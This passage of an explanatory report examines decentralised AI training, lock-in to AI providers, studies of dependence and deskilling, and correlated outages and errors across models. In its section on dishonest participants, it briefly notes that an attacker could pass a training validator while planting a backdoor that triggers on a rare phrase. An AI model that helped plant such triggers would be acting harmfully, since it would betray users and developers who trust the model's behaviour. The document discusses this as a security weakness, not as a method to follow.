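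Epoch AI is more doubtful about the supply of machines than about the technology. Folding@home, the largest project of this kind so far, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have trained a model about as large as GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a frontier training run if spent on AI chips instead. Payment may therefore attract more machines than goodwill, but a network that pays market rates has to find customers for its model, like any other developer.

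The later stages of training are easier to disperse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90 per cent of a run's time, according to Pluralis's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, and the machines that do it only have to run the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. The run for its successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger but centralised. In Pluralis's experiment, ordinary Macs generated the attempts, but a data-centre chip updated the weights, so whoever runs that chip still controls what the model learns from the attempts.

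### Unreliable and dishonest participants

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in a data centre had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but Meta could restart the machines because it owned them. Pluralis-8B relied on contributors' machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times during training. A new machine usually arrived with outdated weights, so it spent 400 steps absorbing the group's averages and another 100 training before its work counted. At about 50 seconds a step, this took about seven hours.

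Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. Someone who earns tokens for computing might send random numbers or copy another participant's work, and a saboteur might try to damage the model. In June 2025, Macrocosmos let anyone join a training run for a model with 15 billion weights, and the run collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks.

Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that scored participants' updates. The validator applied each update it tested to the model and checked whether predictions improved on a small sample of text. An update trained on a participant's assigned text should improve predictions on that text more than on other text, so the validator penalised participants whose updates did not. The system also scaled down unusually large updates to stop one participant from dominating the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted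 updates, and the validator used those from 17.

These checks make it unprofitable to skip work, but they test only whether an update improves the model's text prediction. A careful attacker could probably submit an update that does this and also trains the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a rare phrase. Pluralis instead checks that each machine is running unmodified software, and how well this works depends on how hard the check is to tamper with.

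### Who controlled the runs?

Pluralis's own machines together held the entire Pluralis-8B model, although Avraham and colleagues write that with their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, the only ones contributors could work on. Its machines also did all the averaging.

Pluralis supplied about 56 per cent of the run's computing power, judging by the capacity it reports for each stage and assuming its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the ends. It also ran the only service that could admit participants, and it could expel them by not renewing their credentials. It admitted 208 of the 612 applicants, mainly because it had capped the run at 60 contributors at a time. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized" and describe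 a network without a central organiser as a goal.

Covenant-72B came closer to having no single owner. Anyone with the hardware could apply to contribute without being on an approved list, every participant held a complete copy of the model, and the weights are now public. But the validator decided whose work counted, updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and the organisers changed the training schedule partway through.

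Bittensor, the network that rewarded the participants, had its own centre of power. In April 2026 Covenant AI left the network, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control while claiming to have given it up. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's allegation that Steeves had cut off the project's token payments and taken away its power to moderate its own channels. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent within two hours. Whoever is right, people who had downloaded Covenant-72B could keep it, but its makers now have to train their next model without the network that helped them recruit machines.

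### One owner, many data centres

Large companies can use the same methods to join their own data centres, which disperses the machines but not control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this training by hyperscalers across several sites from training by communities over the internet, which can disperse both.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that companies have a practical reason to spread training across sites, because several gigawatts of power are hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

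*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a relatively small model, with 12 billion weights, across four American regions. It did so over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional one. When hardware failed often, it kept 88 per cent of the system's time productive, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional method. Google can also mix old and new chips in one run, and so use machines that might otherwise stand idle.

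Google probably gains more from these methods than volunteers do. It owns enough computing power to link a few very large sites, which reduces the model's quality less than linking thousands of small ones. Because it owns the sites, it doesn't have to check for cheating or pay contributors in tokens. Its training run can continue through a power cut in one region, but Google's management can still stop the whole run.

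A group of universities or governments could copy Google's arrangement but divide the ownership. If each member had its own data centre, the group would avoid most of the problems of recruiting strangers. If each also kept a full copy of the weights, no member could take the model away from the others. They would still have to agree on what to train, who pays, and what happens when a member wants to stop.

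## How does using an AI provider become dependence on it?

Few organisations will train a large model, alone or in a group. Most rent one, and at first they can easily switch providers. A travel insurer whose staff paste claims into one chatbot can start using another the next day. Two years later, switching may take the insurer months, even if nobody there decided to rely on a single provider.

### How switching costs build up

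The insurer starts by writing prompts, the instructions for how the model should assess a claim. Its engineers test the model on past claims with known outcomes and reword the prompts until it passes. The same wording may not work as well on a different model, so the engineers would have to repeat much of this work if the insurer switched. They could still reuse the test claims, which can be run on any model.

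Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on the insurer's own examples, makes the insurer more dependent on its provider. If the model is closed, the fine-tuned version stays on the provider's machines, and an insurer that leaves keeps only its examples. Many services also store a memory of earlier conversations and cases. Later the insurer may let an agent read its claims database, write to customers and pay small claims. The insurer's security staff have to approve each permission based on how that particular model behaves.

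Contracts can make a provider harder to leave. According to Anthropic's *App building platform*, customers who have committed to spending money with Anthropic can use that money to buy Lovable, a Swedish product that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. A spending commitment to a model provider can therefore influence which other software a customer buys.

| What builds up | What a move requires | What open interfaces save |
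|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewording the prompts and rerunning the tests | Some of the code that calls the model |
| Fine-tuned version of a closed model | Training a new version from the original examples | Almost nothing |
| Stored memory | Exporting and converting it, if the provider allows | Little, unless both services use the same format |
| Agent tools | Connecting each tool to the new model | Most of the work |
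| Agent permissions | A new review of what the model may do | Little |
| Data in one cloud | Copying the data and rebuilding the access rules | Little |
| Staff habits | Retraining, and slower work for a while | Nothing |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, gives models a common way to use outside tools and data. Without a standard, connecting 3 models to 20 tools can take 3 × 20 = 60 separate connectors. With a standard, each model and each tool needs one connector, for a total of 3 + 20 = 23. Adding a fourth model then takes one more connector instead of 20. But MCP doesn't ensure that the new model will use the tools as sensibly as the old one did, so the insurer still has to test it.

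Switching costs let a provider charge more. Suppose that leaving would cost the insurer $120,000 and that it expects to use the new supplier for 24 months. It gains by leaving only if it saves more than

$120,000 ÷ 24 = $5,000 a month.

The insurer's current provider can charge up to $5,000 a month more than an equally good competitor before the insurer has a financial reason to switch. AI may reduce switching costs by doing some of the migration, as it has for developers who move their models from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. It can rewrite prompts and convert data, but the insurer's managers still have to decide what the new agent may do with customers' money.

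### Changing models and changing platforms

Individual programmers can change models within minutes. When Anthropic's Claude went down in September 2025, some switched to models from Z.ai and Alibaba the same day, according to CCStartup's *Developers joke about “coding like cavemen” as AI service suffers major outage* (2025). Programming tools such as Cursor already offered models from several companies, so their users could switch without leaving the program. Larger customers can also switch when the savings justify it, as Stripe did when it adopted open models. These examples don't show how often firms switch.

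Lovable uses models from both Anthropic and Google, so it can send more of its work to one if the other becomes expensive. Its cloud provider is harder to replace because Lovable hosts its customers' apps, databases and logins, and would have to move them all without breaking the apps. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) reports that Lovable announced a partnership in June 2026 that should increase its use of Google Cloud fivefold.

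Customers may tolerate very poor service before leaving a platform. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reported in 2026 that GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, was working properly less than 90 per cent of the time. GitHub's management blamed a 3.5-fold increase in load. The newsletter also reported that Mitchell Hashimoto, a prominent programmer, was leaving. A team that follows him can copy its code in an afternoon, but must also move years of discussions, automated checks and links from other projects.

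### What providers have done to their customers

Providers have used most of the powers that this dependence gives them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after many complained. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to acquire. Windsurf had less than a week's notice.

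The Pragmatic Engineer accused Anthropic in 2026 of quietly making its programming agent worse, banning companies from Claude and raising prices without a clear reason. It also reported steep price rises for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The shortage of chips may explain some of this, since a provider that runs short has to charge more or serve people less well. A customer who notices worse answers usually can't tell whether the provider has changed the model, run out of capacity or done nothing.

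Model makers have also entered their customers' markets. In spring 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with Harvey, Legora and Robin AI, three legal start-ups that build on Claude. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell applications that compete with those of their cloud customers. By contrast, they write, older software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce bought standard inputs from suppliers that had no plans to make the same products.

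### Lovable and Anthropic

Lovable, founded in Stockholm in 2023, became one of the fastest-growing software companies in history without training a large model of its own. By April 2026 it had annual revenue of $400 million and fewer than 100 employees, according to The State of AI's *Lovable Built $400M in ARR on Someone Else's Model* (2026). On 17 April, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which commentators saw as a threat to Lovable. The same month, images posted on X appeared to show an app builder inside Claude's chat window that would do much the same job as Lovable's whole product.

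A made-up example shows why a supplier might compete with its own customers. Suppose an app builder charges each user $20 a month and pays $8 of that to the model's maker, which spends $3 on computing. The maker earns $5 per user. If it sold the same product itself for $10, it would earn $7 per user, before the other costs of running the product. If the app builder matched that price, it would have only $2 per user left after paying for the model, to cover staff, hosting and marketing.

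Lovable has survived so far. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Lovable's annualised revenue rose from $250 million at the end of 2025 to $500 million in May 2026 and $600 million in September. Growth slowed from about $50 million a month to about $25 million. Competition from Anthropic may have contributed, but so may other competitors or a shrinking pool of customers who were easy to win. Anthropic still sells Lovable through its marketplace, presumably because it earns money from Lovable's use of Claude.

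Kaltheuner and Saari fear that European start-ups will take the risk of finding out which applications people want, and that American model makers will then copy the successful ones or buy the companies. Selling to a large American firm suits the investors. Lovable, one such start-up, has 54 shareholders, mostly venture investors, and Google's investment arm CapitalG led its latest funding round. Spotify is a milder precedent, since it became a large company while running on someone else's cloud and fighting Apple for years over app-store fees.

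Lovable can choose between two model suppliers, Anthropic and Google, which protects it if one raises its prices. It is less protected against competition from them, since both also sell their own applications. Open models would help more because their developers cannot withdraw them, but the models would still need to be good enough for Lovable's users.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Money and contracts aside, an organisation also depends on AI if its staff can no longer do the work without it. Italy provided an early test. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Economists could compare Italian programmers with those in countries where nothing had changed. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as

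(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as the approach of Easter.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50 per cent for two business days, based on data on more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. That figure no longer stands, because Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger study that found a very different result.

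The newer paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), compares the work of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time.

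Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban by following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before it, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. They found that the ban cut productivity by 6.4 per cent, as measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

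Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. This criticism is fair, and both results could be right if beginners benefited from losing bad advice for a few days but later suffered from losing good advice. Neither study measures the loss of all AI, because GitHub Copilot remained available and people could bypass the ban with a virtual private network.

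WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes research that used the share prices of Italian companies to estimate the ban's cost and found that the ban hurt them. Because share prices reflect expectations, this suggests that investors thought the ban would do harm, but it ended too soon to show whether they were right.

### Outages of coding tools

By 2026 programmers were using AI for much more of their work, and its failures had become frequent enough to study. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) records 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI had 175 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, totalling 887 hours. Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. Each total is about 5 per cent of the period, although some incidents may overlap and a disruption need not stop the whole service.

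Wu compared these disruptions with the activity of 8,997 operators of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could separate the writing of software from its use. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level. In Wu's statistical model, each extra hour has the same proportional effect, so this works out at about 5 per cent fewer for every hour of disruption:

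0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

Releases recovered somewhat the next day, fell to 0.66 the day after, and rose to 1.23 the day after that. Wu attributes the second dip to programs that were still at an early stage when the AI failed. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, with a margin of error from almost no loss to 31 per cent. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. The same operators' releases of other kinds of software hardly changed, which makes it less likely that something else had stopped the operators from working.

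The results for Base, a second blockchain, were weaker. Releases that operators signed themselves fell to 76% of normal during OpenAI's outages, but total releases of trading programs did not change during outages when all providers were taken together. Wu also cannot see which operators used AI or whether they changed providers. Still, releases on Ethereum would probably not have fallen during an OpenAI outage if everyone there had immediately switched to another model, so some operators seem not to have had one ready, even though several good alternatives existed.

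A company that uses AI to write software can keep using that software when the AI fails. Our insurer, which asks a model about every claim, would have to stop processing claims or process them by hand. It could reduce this dependence by using a model to help write fixed rules for simple claims, which ordinary software could then apply during an outage.

People can also keep what they have learned from AI. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept their faster pace, which suggests that they had learned better ways of answering.

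### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The ten people in the final group included six students, a junior developer and an English teacher. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. The teacher took so much longer to find materials that she felt nervous and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

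Some participants had stopped asking colleagues for help because they worried about bothering them. When they had to ask, two found people more helpful than the models. Several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. But all ten thought language models had held back their skills, and one student said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due. The researchers had chosen people who relied heavily on AI, so the diaries show how dependence feels but not how common it is.

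Reluctance like that student's makes dependence on AI harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to measure how much faster programmers work with AI by randomly forbidding it on some tasks. In its February 2026 update, programmers returning from an earlier study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR warns that the speedup could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. If the people who need AI most refuse to work without it, experiments will tend to understate how much people depend on it.

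### Do people lose the skill?

Losing the ability to do a task is a different problem from doing it more slowly for a few days. The best-known evidence on loss of skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used AI.

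The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months in one country, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill.

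A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
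|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last phases in Norway were not statistically significant for either group. But the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect to have AI again the next day may look less carefully without it, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill.

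People who learn a job with AI from the start may be at greater risk. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI-written software, describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding. The few who asked the AI for explanations seemed to do much better than those who had it do the work for them.

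The review also warns that companies which stop hiring junior programmers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. One company can hire senior staff from another, but this doesn't work if the whole industry has stopped hiring juniors. By the time the industry noticed the shortage, it would need years to train replacements.

### Is AI like electricity?

Participants in a study by Oh and colleagues compared working without AI to living without a dishwasher, a car or a convenience store. Few people could generate their own power or grow their own food either, and specialisation has made people much richer. One participant, a graduate student in computer science, saw no reason to learn to program without AI because she was a researcher and not a developer, and she may well be right.

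*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and notes that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a hospital that has no say over the power station can still decide how to treat its patients and then treat them. On this view, dependence becomes dangerous when a loss or change of supply stops people from reaching the goals they care about.

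Dependence on electricity is fairly safe because several conditions hold:

- A hospital's own generator can replace the grid without anyone having to retrain.
- The power company cannot see what its customers are working on, and it seldom competes with them.
- Regulators usually limit its prices and its right to disconnect people.
- Everyone notices when the power fails.
- Places that cannot tolerate a failure keep generators and test them.

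AI only partly meets these conditions. A backup model may answer differently, providers can compete with their customers, and a model can get worse without anyone noticing. Governments can also order a provider to cut off foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026. A customer can improve its position by keeping a second model ready, and legislators can restrict what providers may do.

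Even if AI were as reliable as the grid, relying on it would differ from relying on electricity because AI can also help decide what to do. Chin and colleagues describe control as a repeated loop in which people or machines observe a situation, decide what to do and act. In a hospital, electricity powers every part of that loop but does not choose the treatment. If the hospital uses AI to read the scans, recommend the treatment and check the results, its staff may be unable to tell whether the AI is still pursuing their goals. Shafiabady therefore wants people in medicine, justice and finance to remain accountable and to document their own reasoning. This would also give them regular practice.

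### What a tested fallback consists of

An organisation needs to know how long each task can wait. The insurer can leave its marketing emails for a week, but a customer who needs an operation abroad may need an answer within the hour. Urgent tasks need a replacement that works immediately, and the rest can stop.

The insurer can switch fastest to a second model if it already has an account, a contract and enough capacity in place. The two models should preferably run on different clouds, because rival providers that share one can fail together. The insurer should run its test claims on both models whenever either one changes. It also needs its own copies of everything that would help it move, including prompts, fine-tuning examples, stored memory, records of past decisions and tool descriptions. A small open model on the insurer's own machines could handle simple claims even if its internet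 connection failed.

If no model is available, people have to do the work, and there may be too few of them. Suppose an insurer receives 350 claims a day, and its ten employees can handle 400 with AI but only 150 by hand. Without AI, the backlog grows by 200 claims a day and reaches 600 after three days. When the AI returns, the team can clear only 50 of those a day on top of new claims, so it needs another 12 working days to catch up. Managers should decide beforehand which 150 claims to handle first each day during an outage.

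Staff also need to practise working without the AI. The insurer can turn it off without warning, measure how long claims take and count the mistakes. An hour is too short, because the traders in Wu's study released fewer programs both on the day of an outage and two days later. The insurer would learn more from a drill of several days, and supervisors could check urgent claims with AI in the background to protect customers. If employees can't handle the urgent claims by hand, the insurer has to train them, hire more people or give the AI less of the work.

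## Do rival providers and models fail independently?

A second AI provider protects an insurer only if the two providers seldom fail together. Suppose each is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = 0.88 hours,

or about 53 minutes a year. But suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from events that stop both, such as a fault in a cloud they share. These events last 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours a year. The providers' other failures still overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 × 8,760 = 0.7 hours, so the insurer has no provider for about 9.5 hours.

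Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event that disables several supposedly separate systems. The table assumes that each provider is down 1 per cent of the time and that a common cause stops all of them.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two providers down together, per year | Three providers down together, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
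| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours | 44 hours |

If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, adding a third provider would cut the insurer's downtime by about 40 minutes a year, while halving the common-cause downtime would cut it by more than four hours.

Failures can also coincide without any common event, because busy hours strain all providers at once. Suppose two providers are each down 1 per cent of the time, and all their failures fall in the busiest quarter of the week. Each is then down 4 per cent of that quarter, which amounts to 2,190 hours a year. If their failures are otherwise independent, both are down together for 0.04 × 0.04 × 2,190 = 3.5 hours a year, four times as long as if the failures were spread evenly.

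### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Most of the times below come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the later end time for ChatGPT comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Service | Began (Pacific time) | Ended | Cause the company gave |
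|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 | 9:15 or 9:55 | A "routing error" |

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because it rents computing from SpaceX in Memphis and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' machines, and it did not name a supplier when it described the problem, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The companies' records show Claude's errors starting seven minutes before Grok's, but the order proves little because companies notice faults at different speeds. If the fault in Memphis caused both outages, customers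 who kept Grok as a backup for Claude had a backup that depended on the same site.

ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is possible. If two of three equally popular services fail and half their users move to the third, its load doubles, which is too much for a service with room for only 20 per cent more users than usual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead blamed a routing error, which it fixed at 8:17, and then had a second period of errors. A surge in users can expose a routing fault, but an ordinary software mistake can also cause one. OpenAI's traffic figures for that hour would probably settle the question.

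Nobody has shown that all three failures had one cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were normal. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a general failure.

Coincidence is also plausible. In Wu's incident records, OpenAI and Anthropic each had disruptions about 5 per cent of the time. If three providers were each disrupted that often, independently, all three would be disrupted at once for about 1.1 hours a year (0.05³ × 8,760 hours). The 5 per cent includes partial disruptions, though, and three failures as large as these would coincide much less often.

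The programming tool Cursor also had problems, which it attributed to the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor offers rival models, but that is evidently not enough if the software or its users cannot switch quickly to one that still works.

### What outage statistics can show

Ookla, which measures internet services, analysed 3.72 million problem reports that Americans sent to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had a combined 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT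 had 2.

These figures do not mean that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which kept its median for the whole period low. As more people used it, a modest fault could produce ten times its median. ChatGPT needed a much larger failure to pass its own threshold, and it had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with about 68,000. Reports also measure how many people noticed and complained, not how long a service was down.

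We can't tell from the totals whether the services failed independently. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, and the other three services had 12 disruption days between them. By chance alone, about 5 of those 12 days (12 × 39 ÷ 90) would coincide with a Claude disruption, so only a count well above five would suggest common causes.

Cloud failures are the clearest common cause of outages across rival AI providers. On 20 October 2025 a fault in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other programs rely on, spread to products built on Amazon's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft's Front Door, which directs web traffic to customers' applications, failed. Ookla cites both as cases in which a cloud fault affected AI users. A company using one AI provider on each cloud could in principle have kept working on both days.

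Even a provider with its own chips may depend on another company's login service or network. In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe says that businesses take on both the cloud's risk and the risk of faults in the AI provider's own systems. A customer comparing two providers therefore needs to know where each model runs and what other services it depends on.

### Programs that make the same mistakes

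An outage is obvious, but if two models wrongly recommend refusing a claim, the insurer may take their agreement as confirmation.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more.

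Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the common mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem, and studying at different universities did not prevent them. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers.

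Knight and Leveson tested only one fairly short program. They concluded that calculations based on independence exaggerate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs that failed had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is much smaller if the points form a long, flat triangle.

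Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Redundancy therefore protects well against one unusually poor supplier, but much less well against a mistake that good suppliers also make.

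### How alike are language models' errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. The random baseline is a little unfair, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too.

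Brand names don't reliably show how different two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models.

Similar errors reduce the value of asking many models. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

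independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine models that graded other models' work was about 0.38, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.38) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the figure above about 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

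A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. On a test of Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but no vote could identify which one.

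Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. That was more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. This was only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. A customer who can only pick among the models' answers cannot get such questions right, even by subscribing to all of the models.

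Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones is more promising than mixing frontier models from different providers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42 when judging which of two answers was better. Google's Gemini models had almost the same correlation with one another, 0.40. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The open-weight models were less accurate, so adding them did not always improve the vote, but they were much better at catching errors that the frontier models shared.

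How much an open model helps may depend on which model it was distilled from. Distillation can pass on a stronger model's weaknesses along with its skills. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how many different attacks it would take to compromise most of a group of models. It took fewer for groups distilled from a common teacher than for the groups of models they had been built from. In a small controlled experiment, distillation increased the weaknesses the models shared without making each one noticeably easier to attack, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change. If the American allegations about distillation are right, some Chinese open models may be less independent of Claude than one would expect of models from different companies.

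### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

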